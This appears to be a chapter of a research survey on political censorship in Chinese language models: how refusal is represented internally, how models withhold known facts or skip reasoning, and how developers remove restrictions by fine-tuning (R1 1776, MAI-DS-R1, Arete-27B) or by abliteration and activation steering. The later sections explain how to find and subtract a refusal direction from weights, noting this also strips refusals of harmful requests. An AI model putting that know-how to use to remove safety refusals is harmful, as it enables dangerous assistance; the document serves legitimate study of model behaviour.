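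In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) tried to trace the steps between recognition and refusal in Qwen3-8B. Frank focused on the model's 1,152 attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. Frank paired 120 sensitive prompts with ordinary ones and swapped a single head's activations between the prompts in each pair. If the head helps start a refusal, giving it the activations from the ordinary prompt should make an ordinary answer more likely, and the opposite swap should make one less likely.

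One head in layer 17 had the strongest combined effect of the ten that Frank tested this way. The signal for a sensitive subject forms in layers 15 and 16. The layer-17 head then attends mainly to the sensitive word, whereas on ordinary prompts it attends to punctuation. Later heads, including several in layers 22 and 23, strengthen the tendency to refuse. When Frank disabled the layer-17 head, five of the six later heads tested contributed less to refusal.

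A host probably couldn't remove a restriction by deleting a single component such as this head. The two swaps closed only 1.13 and 0.34 percent of the gap between sensitive and ordinary prompts, and that gap measured the likelihood the model assigned to a prepared answer, not the text it wrote. In an early test on Phi-4-mini, disabling the corresponding head left all 30 refusals in place, and disabling 26 heads still left 18.

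*Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that the signals for political refusal in an 80-billion-weight Qwen model were concentrated in deeper layers and distributed across many dimensions. Both accounts could be right if refusal starts in the middle of the network and builds up later, but the studies used different methods and models of different sizes.

To test whether political refusals share a mechanism with refusals of dangerous requests, researchers can find a direction for each in the model's activations and calculate the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank found values of at most 0.07 in models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and 01.AI. Zhipu AI's GLM-4 reached 0.93 in its early layers, but only 0.16 when Frank used a broader set of political prompts to find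 the political direction.

A value near zero suggests that a host could remove political refusals and keep the others. *Refusal Steering* reports doing this in the 80-billion-weight model. It doesn't establish that the two kinds of refusal are independent, because separate directions can still affect the same later steps. Frank writes that removing the safety direction also removed political censorship in Qwen3-8B, but in the paper's own figures, 35 percent of the answers after that edit were still refusals and another 23 percent were evasive.

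Directions also don't carry over between models. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4, refusals fell only from five to four out of 48 prompts. Each model seems to need its own analysis, even if the government rules behind the restrictions are the same.

### Silence or the official line

Models that recognise the same subjects can respond to them very differently. One comparison covered four models, including the Qwen and DeepSeek models that gave mostly propaganda in Chinese. GLM-4 answered accurately 88 percent of the time and refused the rest, while Phi-4-mini was evasive in 59 percent of its answers. The classifier could identify sensitive prompts in all four, so recognition doesn't explain the differences. Frank calls the step between recognition and response "routing", meaning whatever the model has learned to do once it recognises a subject.

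Whether a model answers or refuses can depend on the language of the question. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from Zhipu AI, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 political questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square. In Chinese, it refused 3 of 16 questions, one each on Tiananmen Square, censorship and Hong Kong. It can't have refused for lack of knowledge, because it gave the information in English.

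For the Chinese models that refused, a prompt's subject mattered more than its tone. They refused even a neutral question about what happened at Tiananmen Square, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only hostile wordings, such as a prompt calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator. A model that is cautious about political arguments in general would behave more like Phi-4.

Alibaba's newer models seem to have moved from refusing to answer towards repeating the official line. Of 16 Chinese-language prompts, Qwen2.5-7B refused one and Qwen3-8B refused four, but the two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, refused none. An automated judge scored from 1 to 5 how strongly the answers they did give followed the Party's account. The average rose from 4.33 for Qwen2.5 to 4.83 for Qwen3 and 5 for both Qwen3.5 models.

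The perfect score calls for some caution because, in another test, the same judge labelled 43 answers as politically evasive and a human rater agreed on only 14. Two answers from the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model were also short scripts that the judge classed as similar to refusals. Still, the low refusal counts fit Vals AI's much larger comparison.

The official line can have its own pattern in a model's activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for comparing models without specifying in advance what to look for. The researchers used it to find a feature they call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. When they strengthened this feature on questions about controversies in other countries, the model started writing about the Communist Party every time. This suggests the feature is specific to the Party, since a general habit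 of defending governments would probably have produced praise for whichever country the question was about.

### Suppressed reasoning

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, studied refusals first and then a less obvious form of censorship in DeepSeek's distilled models. To find a steering vector for refusal, they gave chat models harmful and harmless instructions and weighted each one by how likely the model was to refuse it. They then added or subtracted the vector while the model wrote.

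Subtracting the vector from Qwen2.5-7B lowered its average probability of refusing harmful requests from 91 to 6 percent on one benchmark. Adding it raised the probability of refusing ordinary requests from 1 to 100 percent. The second result greatly strengthens the case that the vector causes refusals, because damaging a network can stop it from refusing, but random damage is unlikely to make it politely decline ordinary requests. These tests mainly covered harmful and harmless requests, so they don't show that the same vector controls political refusals.

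For political questions, Cyberey and Evans studied three of DeepSeek's distilled models, all built on Qwen 2.5. They used 513 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 that researchers expected the Communist Party to object to.

| Distilled model | Prompts | Refused | Skipped reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | Politically sensitive | 25% | 60% |
| | Harmful | 7% | 2% |
| 7 billion weights | Politically sensitive | 32% | 75% |
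| | Harmful | 23% | 5% |
| 32 billion weights | Politically sensitive | 44% | 75% |
| | Harmful | 26% | 3% |

All three models refused political prompts more often than harmful ones. They also skipped their reasoning on most political prompts, which they almost never did on other prompts. The reasoning trace was empty for nearly every political refusal. It was also empty for another 33 to 44 percent of the political prompts, which the models answered, often following the Chinese government's position.

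The line break after the marker that opens the trace makes it unusually easy to measure whether a model will skip its reasoning. A single break usually leads to reasoning, while a double break means the model is about to close the trace. Cyberey and Evans scored each prompt by the probability of a double break minus that of a single one, and used the scores to calculate a second steering vector, for what they call "thought suppression". Subtracting this vector made the 7-billion-weight model more likely to reason.

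DeepSeek recommends adding a single line break after the opening marker to make sure the model reasons. Cyberey and Evans supplied only the marker, so the model could still skip its reasoning. If Naseh and colleagues' software added the line break, that could explain why they measured much less censorship in the same models.

After the vector was subtracted, the 7-billion-weight model gave reasons why the Tiananmen killings are a taboo subject, including political suppression and government censorship. It had evidently retained some knowledge that it didn't normally use.

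An example about Taiwan is harder to interpret. The unedited model skipped its reasoning and defended the One-China principle. A moderate edit produced reasoning and an answer that acknowledged the dispute, while a stronger one led the model to call Taiwan an independent nation. The answer furthest from Beijing's position isn't necessarily the model's hidden opinion or the most accurate reply, because steering can push an answer past a fair account of a dispute and make it one-sided in the other direction.

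### How much the models withhold

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much knowledge a model withholds overall, using 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and the Great Leap Forward. To choose the questions, they had GPT-5.2 write 960 and Qwen3-32B answer each one five times. They kept the 100 with the least accurate answers, using ten to develop their methods and 90 for the test.

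The researchers also needed a list of correct facts for each question. They had GPT-4.1-mini, an American model, answer every question 20 times, then broke its answers into separate facts. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three answers and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged it correct. For a question about symbols of remembrance for the 1989 protests, the list included candles and the Goddess of Democracy statue. There were more than 1,500 facts in total.

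Each censored model then answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash checked whether the answers mentioned a fact, contradicted it or did neither. A fact counted as mentioned if the ten answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

The researchers compared the models' ordinary answers with answers from several elicitation methods, which draw out information that a model tends to hold back. The most successful methods included showing the model truthful answers on unrelated subjects, having it continue a document instead of replying in a chat, and fine-tuning it on general examples of honesty. For each model, the table gives the results of the method that recovered the most facts. The researchers tried only truthful examples and document continuation on the last three models.

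| Model | Mentioned in ordinary answers | Mentioned with the best method | Still contradicted | Still never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5% | 73.2% | 20.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 85.9% | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 92.0% | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 2.2% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 7.2% | 12.2% |

R1-0528 produced about a quarter of the facts across ten ordinary answers, but 92 percent with the best method. The methods supplied no information about the sensitive subjects, so the extra facts must have come from the model. By this measure, R1-0528 withheld at least 66 percent of the facts. At most 8 percent were unknown to the model, since another method might have elicited some of those.

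By the same calculation, the missing share is at most about 27 percent for the small Qwen3-VL model and at most 8 to 20 percent for the other three. These limits are approximate because a model with ten attempts can guess some facts. For example, candles would be a reasonable guess for a symbol of remembrance anywhere.

The missing share is probably higher for less famous events, because the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for the best-known aspects of each subject and kept only facts familiar enough for GPT-4.1-mini to repeat. The selection also favoured questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely over those it refused. Qwen3-32B refused only about 6 percent of the time, while 37 percent of its ordinary answers contradicted at least one fact.

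### Whether models can recognise their own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the two smaller models to judge whether their earlier answers were false. When the researchers presented the answers as another model's work, Qwen3-32B flagged 81 percent of the untruthful ones and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, was 86 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4.1-mini, which isn't subject to Chinese restrictions, reached 92 percent on the same answers.

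Qwen3-VL reached 83 percent balanced accuracy, almost matching Qwen3-32B, but only when it seemed to be judging another model. When the researchers asked whether its own last reply was inaccurate or biased, its balanced accuracy fell to 34 percent. It flagged problems in 21 percent of its untruthful answers and 52 percent of its truthful ones. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only to 75 percent. A model's denial that it said anything false is therefore poor evidence of what it knows.

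The high scores suggest that the models have some information about which answers are false, but don't show that they have every fact involved. A model could learn that stiff praise for government policy is often unreliable and flag such answers by their style alone. The researchers also left out answers that were hard to classify as truthful or untruthful, which made the task easier.

A classifier that used only the model's activations gave some further support. The researchers trained it on pairs of identical statements, such as "the blue whale is the largest mammal", with the model told to be accurate in one case and inaccurate in the other. Although the training data included no examples about China, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 71 percent on Qwen3-32B's political answers and 83 percent on Qwen3-VL's.

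### When an edit produces nonsense

A model may have learned the facts even if it still gives false answers after someone removes a restriction. Frank's edits to Qwen3-8B are an example. Suppressing the political direction stopped the model from refusing, but only 1 percent of its 96 answers were accurate. In 39 percent it described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen Square, and in another 20 percent it gave the wrong date.

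Frank argues that the direction carried knowledge of the subject as well as the tendency to censor it, so the edit removed both. This is consistent with the fact that edits to the safety direction never produced a wrong event. But the activations for the political prompts may have contained little of the safety direction. If so, the same setting would have changed them much less, and the strength of the political edit could account for some of the damage.

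Missing knowledge seems a less likely explanation. Qwen3-VL, a similarly sized model from the same family, produced 73 percent of the facts in Casademunt and colleagues' test after they fine-tuned it for honesty, so Qwen3-8B probably knows many of them too.

Frank reports better results for three other models, from Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Microsoft, and concludes that they simply answer once the direction is removed. None of them described a wrong event after the edit. But accuracy barely improved, from 15 of 32 answers across the three models to 17. These results show that the edit did little harm, but they are weak evidence that it released much knowledge.

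Trying several methods that interfere with the model in different ways is a better test of whether a particular fact is missing than relying on one. Qwen 2's invented story about the "chained woman" would be a good case to test. If the model described the real trafficking victim under any of the methods, it must have had the information but withheld it. If it kept inventing new stories under all of them, it probably never learned about her, and removing its restrictions wouldn't help.

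## Removal by further training, from R1 1776 to Arete-27B

Further training can address both withheld and missing knowledge, because new examples can change how a model responds and supply facts it never learned. It doesn't require understanding the model's internal workings. Three American companies have used it to remove political restrictions from Chinese models. Perplexity released R1 1776 in February 2025, Microsoft followed with MAI-DS-R1, and Nous Research released Arete-27B in November 2026.

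### The procedure

The developer starts with a list of subjects that the model censors and collects questions about them. Each question then needs a good answer, which a person, another model or even the censored model can write. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model on the pairs. For a question *x* with a good answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, …, training pushes down the sum of

−log *p*_w(*y*_t | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_{t−1})

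over every position *t* in the answer. This is the same measure as in pre-training, but it usually counts only the answer's tokens, and training starts from the released weights. Each step makes the good answer a little more probable and leaves less probability for the refusal or slogan that the model would otherwise have produced.

No set of examples can include every question people might ask, so the developer depends on the change spreading to new questions. This is a reasonable hope, because openness might spread the way censorship did in the Taiwan experiment, where a few dozen censored answers on one subject made a Qwen model censor other subjects too.

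Further training can also cause unwanted changes in unrelated abilities, because the model uses the same weights to produce political slogans and to do algebra. The developer therefore has to test whether the model now answers political questions and whether it is still as capable as before.

### How Perplexity made R1 1776

Perplexity runs a search engine, so it had a practical reason to want a model that answers questions. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of someone asking how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price. A reply that Taiwan is sacred Chinese territory would not help an investor with that question.

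Perplexity had human experts identify about 300 topics that the Communist Party censors. It then built a classifier to recognise text on those topics in several languages and ran it on questions from its users. It kept the questions that the classifier flagged with high confidence, if the user had agreed to let the company train on them, and discarded any that contained personal information. This left 40,000 prompts.

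The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes these prompts as having previously triggered censored responses. According to Perplexity, they had triggered the classifier, which recognises a prompt's subject, not whether R1's answer was censored, so R1 may already have answered some of them properly.

Perplexity found it especially hard to get accurate, well-reasoned answers to the prompts, and The Decoder notes that the company didn't disclose where its answers came from. The source matters because a fine-tuned model also learns the mistakes and biases in its examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, each answer included a chain of reasoning in R1's usual style. R1 normally skipped its reasoning when it censored a question, so these examples would have taught it to reason about censored subjects too.

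Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged whether each response was evasive or "overly sanitized", in the words of Perplexity's *R1 1776*. The original R1 censored its answers to about 85 percent of the sensitive questions, and DeepSeek-V3 to about 73 percent. Among American models, the rate was about 5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1 percent for o3-mini and zero for GPT-4o. R1 1776 also scored zero.

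A score of zero on 1,000 questions doesn't prove that the model never censors. A model that censored 0.3 percent of similar questions would still have about a 5 percent chance of scoring zero, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But if the judges were right, any remaining censorship of this kind of question must be rare.

R1 1776 also kept nearly all of R1's ability on the four English-language benchmarks for which Perplexity published results. Scores on three of them, covering general knowledge, reading and mathematics, differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. The largest difference was on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, where R1 1776 scored 79.8 percent and R1 scored 80.96 percent. The competition has 30 problems, so the gap is about a third of a problem.

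### R1 1776 against R1

Perplexity wrote the test, chose the judges and benefited from the publicity, so outside results are stronger evidence. Naseh and colleagues used Perplexity's API to send R1 1776 all 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and R1 1776 censored none of them. This strongly supports Perplexity's main claim, at least in English. It is slightly weaker evidence about the downloadable weights, because an API host can add a system prompt.

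They then compared the quality of the answers. For 600 of the prompts, taken equally from Reddit, Twitter and the questions that GPT-4o had written, they paired R1 1776's answer with one from the original R1, which they had induced to answer. Two OpenAI models judged which answer in each pair was more accurate, and a third served as a reference:

| Comparison | Original R1 preferred | R1 1776 preferred |
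|---|---|---|
| More accurate, according to GPT-4.1 | 58.17% | 41.83% |
| More accurate, according to o3 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Closer to o3-mini-high's answer, according to GPT-4.1 | 69.83% | 30.17% |

GPT-4.1 preferred R1's answer in 349 pairs (58 percent) and R1 1776's in 251. These figures don't measure how accurate either model was. In most pairs, both answers could have been excellent, with one containing a slightly wrong date, or both could have been poor.

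The judge's preference for R1 is too large to be chance. Random choices would have given R1 about 300 wins, with a standard deviation of about 12, so 349 is about four standard deviations too many. But the judge may have consistently preferred something other than accuracy, such as longer answers or more cautious wording. The third comparison adds little, because being close to o3-mini-high's answer matters only if that answer is right. Naseh and colleagues also had an interest in the result, since they were comparing Perplexity's model with their own, much cheaper method.

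In one example, the judge objected to R1 1776's description of Qin Yongmin, a Chinese dissident, as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. According to GPT-4.1, he was neither. His activism began with the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, and he signed the charter but didn't write it. The original R1 got these points right.

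R1 1776 exaggerated Qin's part in famous events, an error unlike official propaganda. Training on thousands of frank answers about dissidents might teach a model what such answers usually contain, including Tiananmen Square and Charter 08, without teaching it who did what. A single example can't establish this, but it is a risk of any method that rewards a model for sounding frank about subjects it has learned only moderately well.

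### The answers in Chinese

The most serious challenge to R1 1776 came from a much smaller test. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) describes trying the free version on Perplexity's platform within weeks of its release. The model handled most contentious subjects with more nuance than R1 in English, but its answers in Chinese had hardly changed. It still called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China since ancient times", and it praised the Chinese government's record in Xinjiang and blamed foreign forces for false accusations.

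This is surprising, because Perplexity's training prompts and test set were both multilingual. One explanation may be that few of the training prompts were in Chinese. They came from Perplexity's users, so the mix of languages would have reflected its customer base rather than the languages in which R1 was most restricted. The platform could also have been running the wrong model, although nothing suggests that it was. Naseh and colleagues can't settle the question, because they tested R1 1776 only on the English prompts.

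Microsoft did test R1 1776 in other languages, and got a much better result. Microsoft's *MAI DS R1*, the model card for its own retrained R1, describes a set of 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages. R1 1776 and Microsoft's model both answered 99.3 percent of them. (The card says that the model "blocked" 99.3 percent, which is evidently a slip.)

The two findings may be compatible. Microsoft measured how many previously blocked questions the models would now answer, and gave each answer a "satisfaction" score from 0 to 4 for whether it addressed the question. A paragraph stating that Taiwan has always belonged to China addresses a question about Taiwan. Unless Microsoft's graders counted repeating the Chinese government's position as blocking, R1 1776 could have scored well while giving the answers that the China Media Project saw.

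Microsoft also found that R1 1776 did significantly worse than R1 on a set of school mathematics problems in Chinese, a loss that Perplexity's English benchmarks couldn't have detected. Microsoft was promoting a competing model, but the result is specific enough for anyone with the weights to check. If it is right, Perplexity's training changed how the model performs in Chinese without making its Chinese answers on Taiwan any more open.

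### Microsoft's version

To make MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft used about 350,000 examples in many languages on subjects where people had reported bias, far more data than Perplexity used. From Tulu 3, a public collection of training data, it added 110,000 examples about safety and when to refuse. These were meant to keep the model from becoming more willing to help with dangerous requests as it became more willing to discuss politics.

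Microsoft reports that MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776 on 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. This suggests that a developer can reduce political refusals and strengthen refusals of harmful requests in the same round of training, which fits the evidence that models represent the two kinds of refusal in largely separate directions.

MAI-DS-R1 also matched the original R1 in general knowledge and reasoning, including Chinese mathematics, where R1 1776 had done worse than the original. It scored higher than R1 1776 on satisfaction, an internal Microsoft metric. Microsoft made all of these measurements itself.

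According to *MAI-DS-R1*, the retrained model's entry in the Azure catalogue, Microsoft used R1 to write the reasoning and final answers for both sets of prompts. Unusually, this means Microsoft retrained a censored model on that model's own output. R1 would have refused many of these questions or answered them with slogans, so Microsoft presumably found a way to make it answer, or kept only the good answers.

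Training a version of R1 on R1's own answers is reasonable because the model already contains most of the material for a good answer. Casademunt and colleagues had already extracted most of the withheld facts from R1-0528. This method may also be safer than training on someone else's answers, because it is less likely to train the model to make claims it has no basis for. But it can't add new information. Microsoft says it wanted to "fill in information gaps", but examples written by R1 can fill only the gaps where R1 withheld information it had. According to the model card, the new model may also retain biases from the original.

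Few people seem to have used MAI-DS-R1. No provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, has served it since 12 December 2025, according to the site's *Microsoft AI* page. The model's Hugging Face page at one point listed 284 downloads in a month, compared with 57,030 for R1 1776, though the two counts may come from different dates.

Other companies left R1 as it was. Nvidia began offering it to businesses in January 2025, and the China Media Project found no sign that Nvidia had adapted the trial version, which described Taiwan's "reunification" with China as unstoppable. In its product information, Nvidia made developers who used the model responsible for adapting it. Retraining a model with 671 billion weights is expensive, and a company that doesn't expect customers to ask about Taiwan has little reason to pay for it.

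### How Nous Research made Arete-27B

Smaller models have made retraining much cheaper. Nous Research made Arete-27B by retraining Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights, about a twenty-fifth as many as R1. When compressed, Arete-27B fits on a graphics card that a hobbyist might own. *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) explains that the company chose the Qwen model because it was the most capable one that people could run locally, and because it refused, deflected or gave the Party's account on sensitive subjects.

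The examples came from a teacher model called Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines released with open weights. *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Nous wanted an open teacher because many closed models' terms of service restrict distillation. Nous considered Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra but rejected it for a "checkered record" on China.

Nous collected 34,878 prompts on seven topics and had both Inkling and Qwen answer them. It accepted 29,236 of Inkling's answers and trained Qwen to imitate those. The training made two passes (epochs) through the examples, each about 26.4 million tokens, or roughly 900 per example, for a total of 52.8 million. DeepSeek pre-trained the model behind R1 on about 280,000 times as much text.

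The training consisted of 1,202 updates, each based on 48 examples. Nous trained every weight in the language model but froze the part that processes images, since the examples contained only text. It relied on Inkling's answers alone, without reinforcement learning or training the model to prefer one answer over another.

### How Nous scored the answers

Nous wrote its test before it began training. The 803 English prompts cover freedom of expression, state ideology, the state and the free market, education, privacy and surveillance, democracy, and the environment. *Arete-27B* (Park, 2026), a detailed account on a Korean forum for AI developers, breaks them down by type. In 564, the model has to give a documented fact. Another 222 test whether it accepts the official interpretation of an event, and the remaining 17 are worded to rule out an evasive answer.

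Each prompt comes with two to four required facts from a source such as a translated law, a news report or a research paper. The judge was Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It marked each fact as stated, missed or opposed, without knowing which model had written the answer. "Opposed" means that the answer denied the fact or gave the state's account in its place. The fact score follows from these marks:

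| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The answer states every required fact |
| 4 | It misses exactly one |
| 3 | It states more than it misses |
| 2 | It states as many as it misses |
| 1 | It states at least one but misses more |
| 0 | It states none, or opposes any |

Suppose a prompt asks about a lawyer's arrest, and the answer must give the date, the charge and the sentence. An answer that gives only the date and the charge scores 4. An answer that gives all three but denies that the arrest happened as reported can score 0, because contradicting a single fact cancels the credit for the others.

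The scale is uneven. Each prompt has at most four facts, so an answer that states more facts than it misses can miss only one at most, and it gets a 4 or a 5, never a 3. An average of 2.98 therefore doesn't mean that the model stated 60 percent of the facts.

The judge separately marked whether the answer adopted the Chinese state's account as its own, either by replacing a fact with it or by defending the state's conduct while giving the facts. Attributing the official line to the Party didn't count. The judge also had to quote the exact phrase, which prevents vague findings of bias but misses bias by omission. If an answer lists China's achievements and leaves out the arrests, there is no phrase to quote, and the omission only lowers the fact score.

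Nous checked the judge by grading 25 answers by hand, and revised the instructions three times where the judge disagreed. The check was sensible, but 25 answers is a small sample given how often a human rater disagreed with the automated judge in Frank's study.

### The results for Arete-27B

Qwen gave official-line answers to 22 percent of prompts (about 177), and Arete to 0.9 percent (about 7). The average fact score rose from 2.32 for Qwen to 2.98 for Arete. The change was largest on freedom of expression, where official-line answers fell from 60 to 1 percent and the fact score rose from 0.89 to 2.44.

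Nous gave the same test to seven other models:

| Model | Fact score (0 to 5) | Official-line answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling, the teacher | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3.65 | 0.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.22 | 0.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.02 | 0.5% |
| **Arete-27B** | **2.98** | **0.9%** |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16% |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | **2.32** | **22%** |

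(The table shows Arete with its reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, it scored 3.07 and 0.6 percent in provisional results.)

Arete gives official-line answers about as often as the American and French models, and far less often than the other Chinese ones. Nous ran Qwen and Arete at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable token each time, and the other models at 0.6, which allows some randomness. At 0.6, Qwen's fact score was 2.24 and Arete's was 2.88, so the improvement hardly depends on the temperature.

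The fact score is harder to interpret because it also reflects how much a model knows. Many of the prompts ask for details of particular laws and cases, which a model can leave out because it doesn't know them. Google's Gemma almost never gave the official line, yet its fact score was much closer to Qwen's than to Inkling's. Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3 gave the official line in 15 percent of its answers and still had a higher fact score than Arete. The models from outside China have little political restriction to remove, yet their scores ranged from 2.58 to 3.96, a spread about twice as large as the improvement from Qwen to Arete.

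Arete's whole improvement over Qwen came from giving fewer answers that stated nothing or contradicted a fact. Such answers scored 0, and Razzaq reports 359 of them for Qwen and 216 for Arete. Without the zeros, the average works out at about 4.2 for Qwen and 4.1 for Arete, so Qwen's useful answers were already about as complete as Arete's.

Only about 7 of Arete's answers gave the official line, so at least 209 of its 216 zeros had another cause. Some may be refusals or evasions that the training didn't remove. In others, the model may have lacked the facts or made them up. The published totals don't separate these cases. A count of refusals before and after training would be more informative here than the fact score.

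### What the Arete result supports

Nous had an interest in a good result. It argues in its announcement that open models reduce the risk of every AI system sharing the same biases "so long as there are companies like Nous" to modify them. Nous also wrote the questions, picked the teacher and the judge, and ran the tests. But it has published the weights, the training data, all 803 prompts with their required facts, and the grading scripts, which is much more than Perplexity or Microsoft released. Others can use these to try to reproduce the 0.9 percent figure with a different judge.

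Nous also removed training prompts that overlapped with the test, so Arete couldn't simply have memorised the answers to those questions. But the training examples and the test both cover seven topics, apparently the same seven, and two differently worded prompts can be about the same event. The result is therefore good evidence that the training carried over to new questions on familiar subjects, but weaker evidence about subjects Nous didn't include.

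Nous rejected Nemotron as a teacher because of its record on China, yet Nemotron gave the official line in only 0.6 percent of its answers, less often than Arete. Either Nous had evidence from elsewhere, or Nemotron has a kind of slant that these prompts and this judge don't detect, in which case Arete could have it too.

To test general ability, Nous ran its model on two agent benchmarks. The score on Hermes Bench fell from 65.77 to 65.60 percent, which Nous considers noise. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, rose from 67 to 70 percent, though Nous doesn't claim credit for the increase. These results make serious damage to agent skills unlikely, but they provide little evidence about other skills, such as writing or mathematics.

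The biggest gap is the lack of Chinese. As Park points out, the training and test prompts are all in English, and Nous published no results in Chinese. Interpretic AI, using different questions and a broader definition of censorship, judged most of the same Qwen model's Chinese answers to be censored, so the restriction may well be strongest in Chinese. R1 1776 is a discouraging precedent because its Chinese answers on Taiwan and Xinjiang barely changed even though its training included several languages. Arete might do better, since a change learned in English can carry over to other languages. Translating the 803 prompts into Chinese and running the published scripts would be an easy way to find out.

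## Removal by editing weights or activations

A host can also try to remove a restriction without retraining the model, by interfering with the directions in its activations that are linked to refusal. Steering does this while the model runs, whereas abliteration does it by editing the weights once, so every copy of the edited file includes the change.

### Subtracting a direction

Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the idea behind abliteration in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They found a direction by subtracting chat models' average activations on harmless instructions from their average activations on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations suppressed refusals and adding it caused them, as Ko (2026) explains in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*. Frank later used political prompts in much the same way.

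Let *r* be the direction, scaled to a length of one, and *h* the activations for one token. The edit is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*)*r*

This is Frank's formula with the strength set to 1. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, with *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (2, 1). Then *h* · *r* = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves *h*′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *r* because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. If later layers depend on that component to start a refusal, they now get zero.

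The edit removed only one direction but changed both activations. A direction usually involves many activations, so anything else the model represents partly along *r* is lost too.

Abliteration gets the same result by changing the model's weights, so nothing has to be subtracted at run time. Each layer adds its output to the model's activations. If no layer's output has a component along *r*, their sum can't have one either, so it is enough to change the weights that produce those outputs. Ko also describes a variant that changes the weights through which layers take in the activations. Layers can then still produce the signal, but later layers no longer respond to it. Both methods produce an ordinary file of weights that people can copy and run like the original.

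The edits can be limited to certain weights. Ko compared an abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with the original and found that only 144 blocks of weights had changed. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits, can partly undo an edit through rounding. In an abliterated version of one of Nvidia's models, rounding left the direction only about half removed in 28 blocks.

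### Why dangerous requests are affected too

People usually find *r* by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so one would expect removing it to stop a model from refusing the harmful ones. It is less obvious why a single direction would cover requests as different as one for bomb-making instructions and one for a fraudulent email.

Averaging explains part of it. Only a few of the harmful prompts mention explosives, so the activations specific to explosives have little effect on the average. What the harmful prompts share, including the model's tendency to decline them, remains in the difference. Post-training probably contributes too, because a model that learns to give much the same apology to every unacceptable request can use one internal signal for all of them.

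If political refusals depend on the same signal as other refusals, removing it eliminates both. Ko's abliterated Qwen model no longer refused any questions about 1989. But Qwen3-8B still refused many political prompts after Frank removed its safety direction, so the overlap between political and safety refusals seems to vary by model.

Someone who downloads an abliterated model to read about Tiananmen Square may therefore get one that also helps people write malware. "Uncensored" versions of Qwen 3.8 spread quickly on Hugging Face after its release. *« Il fera tout ce que vous lui demanderez »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes them as stripped of their last safeguards.

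### Steering while the model runs

A host can steer a model by running software that adds a vector to the activations, or subtracts one from them, as the model generates each token. The weights stay the same, and the host can change the strength of the steering between questions or turn it off. But the effect depends on that software, so anyone who receives only the weights gets the original restrictions.

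Cyberey and Evans's steering method has a setting that ranges from −1, for the fewest refusals, to 1, for the most. Zero moves the activations to a neutral point between refusing and complying, and at that setting the models they tested refused harmful requests about half the time. They derived their steering vector from harmful and harmless requests, so it weakened the refusals that most developers want to keep.

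In *Refusal Steering*, published in December 2025, three researchers at Multiverse Computing tried to remove political refusals without this side effect. Multiverse modifies open models and sells access to them, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The main test was on Qwen3-Next-80B, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

The researchers first needed to know which prompts the model refused. Looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" didn't work, because the model often recited the government's position or changed the subject instead. They therefore had the model answer each prompt five times and gave the answers to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to judge. Official-line answers and evasions counted as refusals. If *z*ₖ is 1 when the judge calls answer *k* a refusal and −1 when it doesn't, the prompt's score is

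*c* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₅*z*₅

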